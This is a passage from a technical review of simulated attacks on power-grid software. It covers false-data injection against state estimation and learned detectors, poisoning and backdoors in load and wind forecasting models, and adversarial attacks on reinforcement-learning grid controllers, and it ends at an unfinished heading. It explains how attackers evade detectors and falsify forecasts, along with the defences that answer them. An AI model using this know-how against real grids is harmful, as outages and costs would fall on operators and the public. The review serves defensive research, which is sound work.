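The 118-bus grid in their simulation had 591 readings and 235 unknowns, which leaves 356 degrees of freedom. With ordinary meter noise, the statistic should average about 356, with a standard deviation of about 27. Its median for the generated readings was between 8 and 16. Values that low are very unlikely to occur by chance, because hundreds of errors would all have to be small at once. In the triangle, which has only one degree of freedom, a value near zero would be unremarkable because a single error is often small.

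This may be why the test worked better on the larger grid. It caught 99% of the attacks from each of the three generators on the 118-bus grid and between 89% and 93% on the 14-bus grid, with a false alarm rate of about 4% on both. The conventional test caught at most 5%. Standard outlier detectors caught at most 6%, although they used the full set of residuals. They look for data far from the normal range, and the generated residuals were too close to the centre of that range.

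A partly trained generator makes larger errors, which might hide the missing noise. Liu, Wu and Liu checked this for two of the generators on the 14-bus grid. Their test caught at least 61% of the attacks at every training stage they compared, and at least 73% once a generator was good enough to evade the conventional test.

Most of the simulations used independent, normally distributed measurement errors of 1%. When the errors had a different distribution or were correlated between meters, the detection rate on the 14-bus grid fell to 70–88%. A classifier trained on 100 labelled examples each of normal and attacked data still caught about 99% of attacks, but its false-alarm rate rose to 6–10%.

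A more serious limit is that none of the simulated attackers knew about the test. The test relies on a side effect of how current generators learn, and an attacker who knew this would have a clear reason to remove it. Liu, Wu and Liu leave the study of attackers who restore normal-looking residuals to future work.

They also did not try the test on the 300-bus attack, and it may not work there. Their three generators replace every reading with an artificial one. The attack by Islam and colleagues alters only the compromised readings, and it adds a change to each one instead of replacing it, so much of the real meter noise should remain.

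One of the three generators appears in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. In the 300-bus simulation, its artificial readings passed a residual test 96% of the time when the attacker controlled every sensor, but never when the attacker controlled only some, presumably because they clashed with the real readings. Even with full access, they escaped the learned detectors only 12% of the time, but those detectors had trained on examples from this generator. The noise test therefore seems most useful against an intruder who can replace all the data and whose methods the operator has never seen.

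### Twenty generators compared

*GenAI-FDIA* (Razzaque and Hira, 2026) compared 20 generative models on three small simulated grids: a linear 14-bus system, a linear 30-bus system, and an alternating-current 14-bus system. The output of every generative model passed the residual test at least 86.6% of the time on the linear 14-bus system and every time on the alternating-current system.

The learned detector in the study flags readings that it cannot reconstruct from its experience of normal ones. Its performance varied far more than the generators' architectures would suggest:

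- on the linear 14-bus system, no generator escaped it more than 7.4% of the time;
- on the 30-bus system, none escaped it at all;
- on the alternating-current 14-bus system, the best generators escaped it 93.5% of the time.

The third dataset also had about 35,000 samples instead of 2,000, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the physics and how much from the extra training data. Either way, a detection rate measured on one small system is weak evidence of the rate on another.

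Half of the models had a built-in physical constraint, and on the 30-bus system most of these at first did worse against the residual test than models without one. Razzaque and Hira traced this to a flaw in how they had applied the constraint. After they corrected it, all ten passed every time. This result is less alarming than it sounds because the correction uses the full network matrix H, and researchers have known since 2009 that an attacker who has H can pass the residual test.

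The study also varied how much of H the generators received. Its abstract concludes that an attacker with less knowledge is less stealthy, but the detailed results suggest the opposite, since the generators' output generally resembled the reference attacks less as they received more of H. These results measure resemblance, not success against a detector. I would not draw any conclusion from them about how much secrecy protects a grid.

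### Training and padding

Adversarial training is the most direct way to harden a detector. The designer adds manipulated examples, correctly labelled, to the training data so that the model learns to recognise them. In distillation, the designer trains a second model to imitate the first model's graded scores, which is meant to make the second model less sensitive to small input changes.

*Pseudo-Feature Padding* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) compared both with two kinds of padding, on linear models of 14, 30, 118 and 300 buses. The attacker started with false readings that a neural-network detector would normally recognise and adjusted them until the detector classified them as normal. The attacker knew the model and its training data. Controlling 4% of the meters was enough to reduce detection considerably.

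| Defence | 14 buses | 30 buses | 118 buses | 300 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Distillation | 46% | 43% | 40% | 48% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 59% | 60% | 64% |
| Padding with zeros | 94% | 93% | 94% | 95% |
| Padding with pseudo-features | 94% | 92% | 93% | 96% |

The figures are the share of manipulated attacks that the detector caught. Adversarial training helped, but more than a third of the attacks still got through. Distillation helped little. Riya and colleagues explain that it assumes small manipulations, while attacks on a grid can be large, which fits the mathematics of false measurements.

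Padding adds invented numbers to the detector's input, so a detector for the triangle might receive its three readings along with several invented ones. In the pseudo-feature version, a statistical model identifies the readings that matter least to the result. Each time the detector runs, the software draws new invented numbers from the usual range of those readings. False readings that an attacker has tuned to the unpadded model then no longer have the intended effect. The pseudo-feature version builds on the random padding that Li and colleagues proposed in 2021.

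Pseudo-features did no better overall than zeros, performing slightly better on two systems and slightly worse on the other two. The argument for using them is that an attacker could learn about the zeros and allow for them, but could not predict random numbers. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it because the attacker did not know about the padding.

This also makes the comparison with adversarial training unfair, because the attacker had full knowledge of the adversarially trained detector but only partial knowledge of the padded one. Some of the difference between 60% and 94% must come from the attacker not knowing about the padding, and the results do not show how much. An attacker who knew about it might look for false readings that work whatever the random numbers are. Riya and colleagues expect the defence to withstand adaptive attacks but leave the test to future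 work.

Padding also protects only the learned detector. The residual test still relies on H, so a falsification of the form Hc passes it.

### Moving the target

An operator can also use moving-target defence, which changes the system details an attacker needs to know, often with equipment that adjusts the reactance of some lines. The operator updates the measurement matrix H after each change, so the attacker's copy goes out of date.

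In the first triangle, the hidden falsification raised P13 and P23 by 0.3 each. Suppose the operator has secretly raised the susceptance of line 1–3 from 10 to 12. The control centre can calculate the angle between buses 1 and 3 directly, as P13/12, or through bus 2, as P12/10 + P23/10. The falsification adds 0.025 to the direct result and 0.03 to the indirect one, so the two no longer agree.

However, the disagreement is too small to trigger the alarm. The residual norm is about 0.03, and with meter noise of 0.02, its square is only 2.3 times the noise variance, below the alarm threshold of 6.6. The operator would need to make a larger change. Altering line 1–2 instead would have left no residual, because the falsification does not involve that line. Detection therefore depends on which lines the operator alters and by how much. Altering a line also redirects real power, which may make dispatch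 more expensive.

An attacker who learns from data could also adapt when the operator alters the lines. The 300-bus attack needed only past readings, not a copy of H, and a patient intruder could collect new readings after each change. The operator would have to alter the lines faster than the intruder could relearn them.

*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to the labels on measurements. PMUs, which measure phase angles directly, usually send their readings to the control centre through a device called a concentrator. In this design, the concentrator repeatedly shuffles the labels of many of the sensors. The control centre restores the original labels either with a secret number that it shares with the concentrator or by predicting what each sensor should read. A reinforcement-learning controller decides how many sensors to relabel, which ones, and how to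 restore their labels.

In the triangle, an intruder might add 0.3 to the two streams labelled P13 and P23. If the stream labelled P13 carries P12, the control centre ends up with 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. The flows around the loop are then out of balance by 0.6, so the residual test raises an alarm.

On the 14-bus system without relabelling, 31% of the false readings reached their intended target undetected. When the concentrator relabelled every sensor, the share fell to about 1%. With the trained controller, it was between 1.7% and 2.9% on systems of 14, 57 and 118 buses. Even without relabelling, the ordinary check found most of the falsified sensors, so these were not the perfectly hidden attacks described in the theorem.

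Unlike the other studies of defences, Haider and colleagues then trained an attacker against their own defence. This attacker could see what share of the sensors had new labels and how the control centre was restoring them, but not which labels had moved. Undetected hits stayed between 1.1% and 2.6%, but the attacks still did damage. On the 57-bus system, the restored readings at the targeted sensors differed from the true ones by 58%, compared with 32% for attacks that did not adapt. A false reading that misses its target still alters another reading, and the control centre may be unable to recover the true values.

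The secret number is another weak point. In a version that relied on it entirely, an attacker who had stolen it did better than one facing no defence. With 20% of the sensors relabelled, 46% of the false readings reached their target undetected. Relabelling also misdirects only an intruder who alters the data after the concentrator has changed the labels. Someone who tampers with the sensor, or with its link to the concentrator, should still hit the intended reading.

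### Which defences faced an informed attacker

The detection rates in the next table are not directly comparable because the attacks and test systems differ. The last column is more useful for judging how much to trust each figure.

| Defence | Attacks caught | What the attacker knew about it |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed detector (Islam and colleagues) | 26% for the best detector | Nothing |
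| Adversarial training (Riya and colleagues) | 59–64% | The model and its training data |
| Pseudo-feature padding (Riya and colleagues) | 92–96% | The model and its training data, but not the padding |
| Test for missing noise (Liu, Wu and Liu) | 89–99% | Nothing |
| Relabelled sensors (Haider and colleagues) | 92–94% of the sensors hit | How many labels had moved, but not which |

Padding and the noise test scored high, but only against attackers who were unaware of them. Adversarial training scored modestly against an attacker who knew the model, but that score is probably a better guide to how it would perform in wide use. Of the high scores, the one for relabelling is the most informative, because a defence can reasonably rely on a secret as long as it still works when attackers know its method. The result for physics-informed detectors is discouraging because the attacker usually evaded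 them without knowing anything about them.

### False alarms

A control room would run a detector many times a day, nearly always on genuine data, so even a low false-alarm rate could produce many false alarms. If the detector ran once a minute, or 1,440 times a day, a rate of 1.25% would produce 18 false alarms a day. The 4.1% rate that Liu, Wu and Liu measured on the 118-bus system would produce 59, and the 5.36% rate that Islam and colleagues measured would produce 77. Running the detector once an hour would reduce the last figure to about one a day, but an attack could then go unnoticed for most of an hour.

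If a grid suffers one hour-long attack a year, and the detector with the 1.25% rate catches 98% of falsified readings, it will raise about 59 genuine alarms and 6,570 false ones over the year, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. The detectors in the 300-bus study caught an average of 16% of the new attacks, and a detector with their average performance would raise about 9 genuine alarms and 28,000 false ones.

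This problem is hard to see in test sets because they contain a far higher share of attacks than a real grid's data would. For example, half of the samples Riya and colleagues generated were false. With that mix, even a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate looks precise.

An operator could wait for several alarms in a row before acting. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1.25% would produce three in a row only about once a year. But they are unlikely to be independent, because meter drift or an unusual storm can last for hours and would probably set off the detector repeatedly.

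If staff have to investigate every alarm, 18 a day is a burden, and they may start to ignore them. If the software automatically discards suspicious readings, each false alarm removes good data from the state estimator's input, possibly during the unusual conditions when operators need it most.

### Synthetic loads and clean labels

All of these false-alarm rates come from simulated normal operation, which is more regular than real operation. Islam and colleagues took actual hourly demand from PJM, a large American grid operator, and divided it among the buses using invented patterns for homes, businesses and factories. Liu, Wu and Liu scaled load records from Texas and divided them proportionally among the buses, so the loads presumably rise and fall together far more than they would in practice.

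Real loads can also jump, for example when a utility switches a group of customers from one substation to another for maintenance. Demand then falls at one bus and rises by the same amount at another, as it appears to in a load-redistribution attack. A detector that has never seen such switching might well raise an alarm, and the simulated data can't be used to estimate how often that would happen. Changes to the network itself cause similar problems, but Islam and colleagues kept the network and the meters fixed throughout, and Liu, Wu and Liu left changing networks to future work.

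Simulated data also come with perfect labels. A utility's data archive contains meter faults, maintenance work and mistyped settings, mostly unlabeled, and conceivably some past intrusions. A utility that trains a detector on this archive has to treat nearly all of it as normal, so the detector may learn to accept some kinds of bad data.

The untidiness of real grids would also hinder attackers. An attack-generating model trained on a stolen archive would learn the archive's errors too, and the network might change between the theft and the attack. It is therefore unclear whether real detection rates would be higher or lower than the simulated ones. The simulated false-alarm rates are more likely to be too low than too high, because real grids produce many unusual readings that are not caused by attacks and that the simulations leave out.

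Operators can measure false alarms by running a detector alongside their existing software for a few months, without letting it affect operations, and investigating each alarm. Detection rates are much harder to measure on a working grid because doing so requires attacks. Razzaque and Hira point out that real attacks are rare and concealed, and an operator can hardly feed false readings into a live control room to test a detector.

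## Simulated manipulation of load and renewable forecasts

An intruder has to get into the utility's own equipment or communications to falsify meter readings. Forecasts depend partly on outside data, so an attacker may be able to distort them without that access. Forecasts also lack an equivalent of the residual test, because the operator can't compare a forecast with actual demand until the day it covers.

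### How a forecast becomes a schedule

Operators plan around net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. Large thermal power plants can take hours to start, and once on or off they usually have to stay that way for a while. The operator therefore decides a day ahead which generators will run in each hour, a step called unit commitment. Software looks for the cheapest set that can meet the forecast net load with some spare capacity, called reserve. The next day, dispatch software divides the actual load among the running generators.

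If the forecast is too high, the operator pays to run generators that the grid does not need. If it is too low, too few generators are running. Reserve covers a small gap, and fast-starting plants or imports may cover a larger one at a higher price. If these run out, the operator has to shed load. A forecast can also have the right average but the wrong shape. If it flattens a steep morning rise, the scheduled generators may be unable to increase output quickly enough.

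### Why the inputs are exposed

According to *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025), weather data often lack rigorous cryptographic authentication, so a utility may be unable to tell whether someone changed them in transit.

The weather service itself could also receive false data. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) showed that small false observations can alter the extreme-weather forecasts of GenCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, while barely changing the statistical properties of its input. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) steered other AI weather models towards chosen forecasts for particular places. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) cites a breach of four US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration websites that temporarily disrupted the agency's satellite imagery, though a disrupted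 feed is much easier to notice than a falsified one.

*Bi-Level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data* (2021) notes that energy models need regular updates as new data arrive. This leaves demand history exposed to poisoning.

*A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) found that long input histories, external data and continuous retraining all matter for forecast accuracy. Each also gives an attacker more data to falsify, but removing them would make forecasts worse.

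### False temperatures and false wind speeds

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, trained three kinds of neural network to forecast Swiss demand a day ahead, using hourly demand from 2015 to 2017 and weather forecasts for major cities. The simulated attacker could change only the temperatures, by up to 4°F (2.2°C), and did not know the models' internals. The attacker either built a stand-in model from a copy of the training data or queried the real model, as a customer of a commercial forecasting service might. Both methods worked, and querying the real model usually did slightly more damage.

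In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) simulated an attacker who had full knowledge of the model but could change the wind speed data by only about 0.5 metres per second. They tested models that forecast the output of ten wind farms and a different kind of model that used weather maps to forecast Germany's total onshore wind output.

| Study | Forecast | Permitted change | Normal error | Error under attack |
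|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Swiss demand | 4°F | 1.5–1.7% | 9–13% |
| Heinrich and colleagues | Single wind farms | 0.5 m/s | 12.9% | 15.3% |
| Heinrich and colleagues | German wind output | 0.5 m/s | 5.2% | 46.2% |

The demand errors are averages relative to actual demand, while the wind errors are root-mean-square errors relative to installed capacity, so the two are not directly comparable.

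Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the two wind models responded so differently because of the number of inputs they take. The wind-farm model receives a short series of wind speeds, while the national model reads five maps of Germany, each with 8,500 grid cells, for every hour it forecasts. An attacker can slightly raise or lower thousands of these values in whatever pattern affects the model most. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the national model, so an engineer who tested it only with random noise would have concluded that it was safe.

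The national model's response was also physically unreasonable. Heinrich and colleagues chose the 0.5 m/s limit so that changes within it should never alter the output of a common German turbine by more than 10% of its rated power, yet the forecast error rose by 41% of installed capacity. That is more than 20 gigawatts, which a forecaster would probably notice, so a careful attacker would aim for a smaller error. Attacks in the study that pushed the forecast towards a chosen shape, such as a steady rise, also succeeded against the national model.

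### Transformers and foundation models

Newer forecasters often use transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. In *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*, their error was 6.6–10.7% lower than that of established methods. Some are foundation models, which are trained on data from many fields and can forecast a new series without further training.

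Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six time-series foundation models on eight datasets, including electricity and solar data. The attacker altered past values of the series being forecast. TimesFM was the most vulnerable model. When the attacker had full knowledge of it, the attacks increased its error by about 27 times the normal error on electricity data and 49 times on solar data. UniTS was much more robust, with error increases of 18% and 34%, respectively.

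Full knowledge is a more realistic assumption here than for a utility's private model, because Zhang and colleagues used officially released copies, which an attacker could also get. But they allowed large changes, and the averages include cases where the attacker altered every past value by amounts comparable to the normal variation in the series. Many such changes would be easy to notice in a utility's demand records. Zhang and colleagues also warn that these ratios can exaggerate the damage when a model's normal error is very small.

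A small rise in error under attack doesn't always mean that a model is robust. On electricity data, TimeMoE's error rose by only 19% under the full-knowledge attack but by 37% under one that used only queries. An attacker with full knowledge can also use queries, so the 19% figure must understate the model's weakness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TimeMoE's design interferes with attacks that follow its gradients.

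They also found that longer input histories made forecasts more accurate in the absence of an attack but made attacks more damaging. When the attacker could alter half the values, extending the history from 128 to 512 steps increased the error under attack more than sevenfold. They did not test any defences.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning can distort a forecast long after the intruder has gone. Suppose demand rises by 1.5% for each degree of heat, but an intruder lowers the archived demand for hot days, and the retrained model predicts a rise of only 1.2%. In a heatwave 10 degrees above normal, its forecast would be too low by 3% of normal demand, even if every weather reading that day was genuine. Testing the model on the same archive would not reveal the error, because the test data would be false too.

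*Data Poisoning* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers altered the demand history, the temperature history or both. All three changes made the forecasts worse, even with detectors in place. The paper also covers federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without revealing their own data. This limits the influence of any one participant, but a compromised participant can send false updates. It reviews a study that proposed detecting these updates by grouping similar ones and looking for outliers.

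A backdoor is a more selective kind of poisoning. The model forecasts normally until a trigger pattern appears in its input, then produces a forecast the attacker chose in advance. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built backdoors into transformer-based models that forecast small-scale generation, such as rooftop solar, on local networks. They designed the backdoors to evade anomaly detection, and checking a model's accuracy on clean data would not expose them either.

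They assume that the attacker cannot see the forecaster's internals, but their method trains the trigger and a forecasting model together. This approach seems to fit a dishonest supplier of data or ready-made models better than an outsider who slips a few records into an archive. An earlier poisoning method they describe altered half of the training samples, which would be hard to do unnoticed in a well-kept archive.

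### How serious is a 600 MW error?

Suppose a grid operator forecasts 20,000 MW of demand on a hot afternoon, and demand rises by 1.5% for each degree Celsius. If an attacker lowers the temperature forecast by 2 degrees, the demand forecast falls by 3%, or 600 MW, to 19,400 MW.

An error of this size would not look unusual. The Swiss models had an average error of about 1.6% on genuine data, which would be 320 MW here. If errors follow a normal distribution, demand would exceed the forecast by 600 MW or more in about 7% of hours without any attack. A weather forecast that has not been tampered with can also be wrong by 2 degrees.

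The damage depends on the size of the reserve. Chen, Tan and Zhang assumed a reserve of 3% of forecast demand. If the false forecast is 19,400 MW and actual demand is 20,000 MW, the reserve is 582 MW and the operator schedules 19,982 MW of capacity. That is 18 MW too little, even with the entire reserve in use. With ordinary forecast errors added, the scheduled capacity would fall short about half the time, compared with 7% normally.

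Real grids should do better than this. Generators come in large blocks, so the scheduled capacity usually exceeds the minimum. Operators also update their forecasts during the day, and would see demand running above the forecast for hours before the peak. But reserve is also meant to cover the sudden loss of a power plant, so a grid that has used it up is vulnerable even if nobody has lost power yet.

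The calculation also assumes that the model responds to false temperatures as real demand responds to real ones, but the Swiss models responded much more strongly. At 1.5% per degree Celsius, a change of 4°F should move demand by about 3.3%, while the average error under attack was 9–13%. A change of just 1°F moved some forecasts by more than 500 MW, when Swiss demand was normally between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. The false temperatures varied from hour to hour in ways that strongly affected the model, whereas real demand would hardly respond to such small changes. On a 20,000 MW grid, a 10% error would be 2,000 MW, far more than the reserve in this example.

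### From forecast error to harm

Most research on forecast manipulation measures only the size of the forecast error, but a few studies feed the false forecasts into a simulated grid. Chen, Xie and colleagues name only five such studies in their review of earlier work.

Chen, Tan and Zhang scheduled seven generators with a combined capacity of 11,900 MW to meet Swiss demand. When the attacker raised the forecasts slightly, the extra cost was small and came mostly from starting unnecessary generators. With larger changes, it reached four or five times the normal cost of an hour's operation on some days. Lowering the forecasts was more dangerous. With temperature changes of up to 4°F, the operator had to shed load on 27–31% of the days in a ten-week test. In one example, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500 MW generator off, and midday demand exceeded the forecast by more than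 1,000 MW.

*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up, added transmission lines and a separate forecast for each bus. Its 14-bus system had over 1.5 times as much generating capacity as peak demand and never shed load with genuine forecasts. An attacker who knew the network and could change temperature data by 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. Falsifying the forecast for a single bus could cause load shedding on more than 40 days. The paper also tested a 118-bus system but reported only one day, as an illustration.

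These results show that a grid with plenty of power plants can still run short of power if the plants it needs are off. But the rates of load shedding are probably much higher than a real grid would see. In both simulations, the operator accepted the false forecast and could use only the generators scheduled the day before. Real operators could revise the forecast, turn on fast-starting plants or buy power from a neighbouring grid. Neither study measured how many of the shortages these actions would have prevented.

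Higher costs may be a more realistic concern than blackouts, because false forecasts can waste money without causing an emergency. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* (2022) used Texas demand and power-plant data from ERCOT to estimate that a 5% attack on the load forecast would add $200 million to generation costs over a quarter, an increase of about 17%. The attacks lowered costs in some hours, so an operator might struggle to spot a pattern. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) cites a similar result, in which attacks on inertia forecasts significantly raised operating costs.

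A grid has less room for error when it is recovering from a blackout. Only a few generators may be available, and customers tend to use more power than usual because heaters and air conditioners all restart at once. Chao and colleagues simulated an attack during such a recovery on a modified 123-bus local network, with the attacker changing only a few weather inputs. Some stages of the restoration plan became impossible, either because supply could not match demand or because generators could not change their output fast enough. Critical customers could therefore stay without power for longer.

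The size of a forecast error is a poor measure of the damage it causes. The backdoor in *Mind the Intention* distorted forecasts less than an earlier method did but caused larger operating losses, because its designers chose the distortion for its effect on operations. An error of 300 MW at the evening peak can do more damage than one of 1,000 MW at night, when many generators have spare capacity.

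### Defences

In the 600 MW example, suppose the utility gets temperature forecasts of 32, 32 and 30 degrees from three suppliers, and the last is false. If the utility uses the middle value, the attack has no effect, and the disagreement may prompt someone to investigate. To change the result, the attacker would have to falsify two of the feeds. However, suppliers often rely on the same public observations and weather models, so false data from a common source could reach all of them, even if the utility authenticates each feed.

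**Plausibility limits.** A utility can reject temperatures that are too far from the season's normal range or from those in neighbouring cities. This stops crude attacks, but the attacks described above made only small changes, and Chen, Tan and Zhang note that the false temperature curves still looked much like the true ones. Limits on the output may work better. A utility could compare a learned wind forecast with a simple calculation from the turbines' power curves. Falsifying wind speeds by up to 0.5 m/s should move that calculation by no more than about 10% of capacity, so a jump of 40% in the learned forecast would stand out. Similarly, if a small change in temperature moves the demand forecast far more than it ever moved real demand, the error is probably in the model.

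**Robust training.** Heinrich and colleagues retrained their models on manipulated wind speeds. The national model's error under attack fell from 46.2% to 7.8%, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the retrained model. This is stronger evidence than most defences of grid software have, although the attacker was held to the same 0.5 m/s limit used in training. Retraining also raised the error on genuine data from 5.2% to 6.2%, so the operator would have extra reserve or worse schedules every day, even if no attack ever came. For single wind farms, the error under attack fell only from 15.3% to 15.0%. Heinrich and colleagues also suggest adding up forecasts from robust models of single farms, but nobody yet knows whether this would be as accurate as a forecast from weather maps.

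**Blended models.** ERCOT's tools average several models, and many forecasters do the same to improve accuracy. How much this helps against an attack depends partly on how many of the models use the false data. If only one of three equally weighted models uses the false temperatures, the 600 MW error shrinks to 200 MW. If all three use them, averaging may not help much. The Swiss attacks also worked when designed on a stand-in model, so differences between models offer limited protection. A better blend would include a model that doesn't use weather data. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes models that use only past demand from those that also use outside data. A model that uses only past demand would probably miss a sudden heatwave, but a large gap between the two kinds of forecast would be a useful warning.

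An experienced forecaster can compare tomorrow's forecast with similar past days, and would probably question one that was wrong by 10%. An error of 3% is within the normal range, so the forecaster would have little reason to object. The simulations by Chen, Tan and their colleagues had no human reviewer, so they can't show how much one would help. A review is likely to be most useful if the forecaster sees the separate weather feeds and models, because a single blended number hides the differences between them.

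**Reserve and storage.** An operator can also prepare for wrong forecasts without knowing the cause. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* proposes using batteries, which can respond within the day when the schedule turns out to be wrong. Extra reserve serves the same purpose but costs money every day it is held, so it makes sense mainly when the forecasts disagree. In the 600 MW example, an operator who saw that one supplier's forecast was 2 degrees below the others could schedule another 600 MW for that afternoon and cancel it once the morning's demand showed which forecast was right.

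## Simulated attacks on controllers trained by reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning controller chooses actions itself, so a false reading can directly cause it to change a transformer setting or open a line. A false forecast causes damage less directly, through a schedule that other software and people still have to carry out. The experiments described here were all run in simulation.

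### How such a controller learns

At each step, the controller receives a state s, a list of readings such as voltages and line flows, and picks an action a. A simulator calculates what the grid would do next and returns the new state s′ and a reward r, a number that is higher when the grid runs well. As Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out, training aims to maximise the return

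G = r0 + γr1 + γ²r2 + …

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Many controllers learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Training starts with largely random actions. After each one, the software compares Q(s, a) with

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It then adjusts a neural network to reduce the difference. Once trained, the controller picks the action with the highest Q, so an attacker only has to alter the readings enough for a bad action to come out on top.

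One common task is voltage control on a local distribution network. A typical permitted range is 0.95 to 1.05 times the nominal voltage. Solar panels raise voltages on sunny afternoons, and demand lowers them in the evening. The controller can adjust transformers, switch capacitor banks, charge or discharge batteries, and set the reactive power of solar inverters, which connect the panels to the grid. It loses reward when voltages stray from nominal, when the lines waste power, and when devices switch too often.

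The other task comes from the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, which *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes as a major benchmark for controlling transmission grids. Every five minutes, the controller can change generators' output, switch lines, or rearrange the connections inside a substation to reroute power. Pan, Lee and colleagues counted about 2 × 10²¹ possible arrangements for a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021). A run ends with a blackout or after a fixed time, so survival time is a natural measure of success.

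Reinforcement learning alone may not be enough for this task. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) combined it with a search over future actions and concluded that a reliable controller also needs some rules from grid engineering. The attacks described below targeted earlier controllers, several of them from the 2020 competitions.

### Why one wrong action can lead to others

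A false temperature doesn't change the weather, and the next forecast can start from fresh data. A controller's action does change the grid. If an attacker adds a falsification δ to the readings at time t, the controller's action is

a(t) = π(s(t) + δ(t))

and the grid moves to

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), w(t))

where π is the trained rule that turns readings into actions, f is the physics of the grid, and w stands for weather and demand. The attacker has touched only the readings, but the true state now depends on the falsification, and the next action starts from that state.

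Suppose that every hour a controller corrects half the gap between the voltage reading and its target of 1.00. The true voltage is 1.00, but an intruder lowers every reading by 0.06. The controller receives 0.94 and raises the voltage to 1.03. An hour later the reading is 0.97, so it raises the voltage to 1.045, and in the third hour to 1.0525, which is above the limit. The operator's screen shows the altered readings, so the voltage appears to be low but recovering toward 1.00.

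The effects of an attack can last after it ends if the controller manages batteries. If false readings cause the controller to empty a battery at noon, the battery can't supply power during the evening peak, even if every reading is genuine by then.

Feedback can also undo errors, so they don't always accumulate. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) describe a simulated attack in which the grid deviated sharply from its normal course and the controller brought it back in about 20 steps, or 100 minutes. After a second, smaller deviation, the controller needed about 200 steps.

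### Observations, rewards and the environment

An attack on a controller's observations is ordinary false data injection. An attack on the environment changes the grid itself, for example by disconnecting a line, and the controller may still receive accurate data about the change. An attack on the rewards corrupts what the controller learns.

A utility might train a controller on records of past states, actions and rewards. An intruder who raises the recorded reward for leaving a battery idle at the evening peak can teach the controller to leave it idle, even though every reading in the records is genuine. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) showed that an attacker can make a learner adopt a chosen policy by changing only the rewards in its training set. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studied an attacker who alters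 rewards during learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021) still found very few studies of defences.

These general results do not come from grid experiments. According to *Data Poisoning*, research on poisoning in smart grids has looked mostly at sensor and measurement data. Tjhay and colleagues leave rewards out of their tests because they expect utilities to keep reward functions and models in secure IT systems, where staff can quickly restore or retrain them. Their argument is reasonable for a controller that learns once, in a simulator, but less convincing for one that keeps learning from live operation, because the software would calculate its rewards from the same meters that supply its observations.

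### Voltage control on a 123-bus network

In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained controllers that acted once an hour on the IEEE 123-bus distribution network with 20 solar systems. The attacker knew the controller's internals and could change each voltage reading by up to 0.1, but could not change the other inputs, such as the batteries' charge and the devices' previous settings.

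Chung and Zhang tested three controllers over 50 simulated days. One had trained only on genuine readings. The other two had also trained on manipulated readings, one against an attack that calculates its changes in a single step and the other against an attack that refines them repeatedly.

| Training | Attack in the test | Reward without attack | Reward under attack | Voltage violations under attack |
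|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine readings only | Single-step | −7.11 | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| Genuine readings only | Refined | −7.11 | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| Single-step attacks | Single-step | −6.88 | −9.43 | 0 |
| Single-step attacks | Refined | −6.88 | −10.35 | 257 |
| Refined attacks | Single-step | −6.73 | −9.16 | 0 |
| Refined attacks | Refined | −6.73 | −8.49 | 0 |

The rewards are sums of penalties, so values closer to zero are better. A violation is a voltage outside the range of 0.95 to 1.05. The controller without adversarial training had 650 violations even when nobody attacked it, about one every two hours. The refined attack raised the rate to between four and five an hour.

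The single-step attack reduced the reward more, but the refined attack caused nearly twice as many violations. The reward also includes power losses and switching, so it is an imperfect measure of safety. The refined attack also needed smaller changes. Of its altered readings, 44% reached the permitted maximum, compared with 92% for the single-step attack.

Adversarial training seems to have worked very well. The controller trained on refined attacks had no violations under either attack, and it did slightly better than the original when there was no attack. But Chung and Zhang tested it only against attacks of the same kinds and maximum size as those used in training.

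The permitted change of 0.1 is also very large, at twice the distance from the nominal voltage to the limit. A healthy bus could therefore appear to be at 0.90 or 1.10. Such readings would normally set off alarms, but the experiment did not include bad-data detection.

The controller may have avoided every violation, even though its voltage readings could be this wrong, by learning to rely less on them and more on the inputs that the attacker could not change. That would work as long as the test days resembled the training days, which they probably did, since both came from the same small set of load profiles with random variations. Such a controller might respond badly to a real and unusual voltage problem, which the experiment did not test.

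### Stopping a controller from acting

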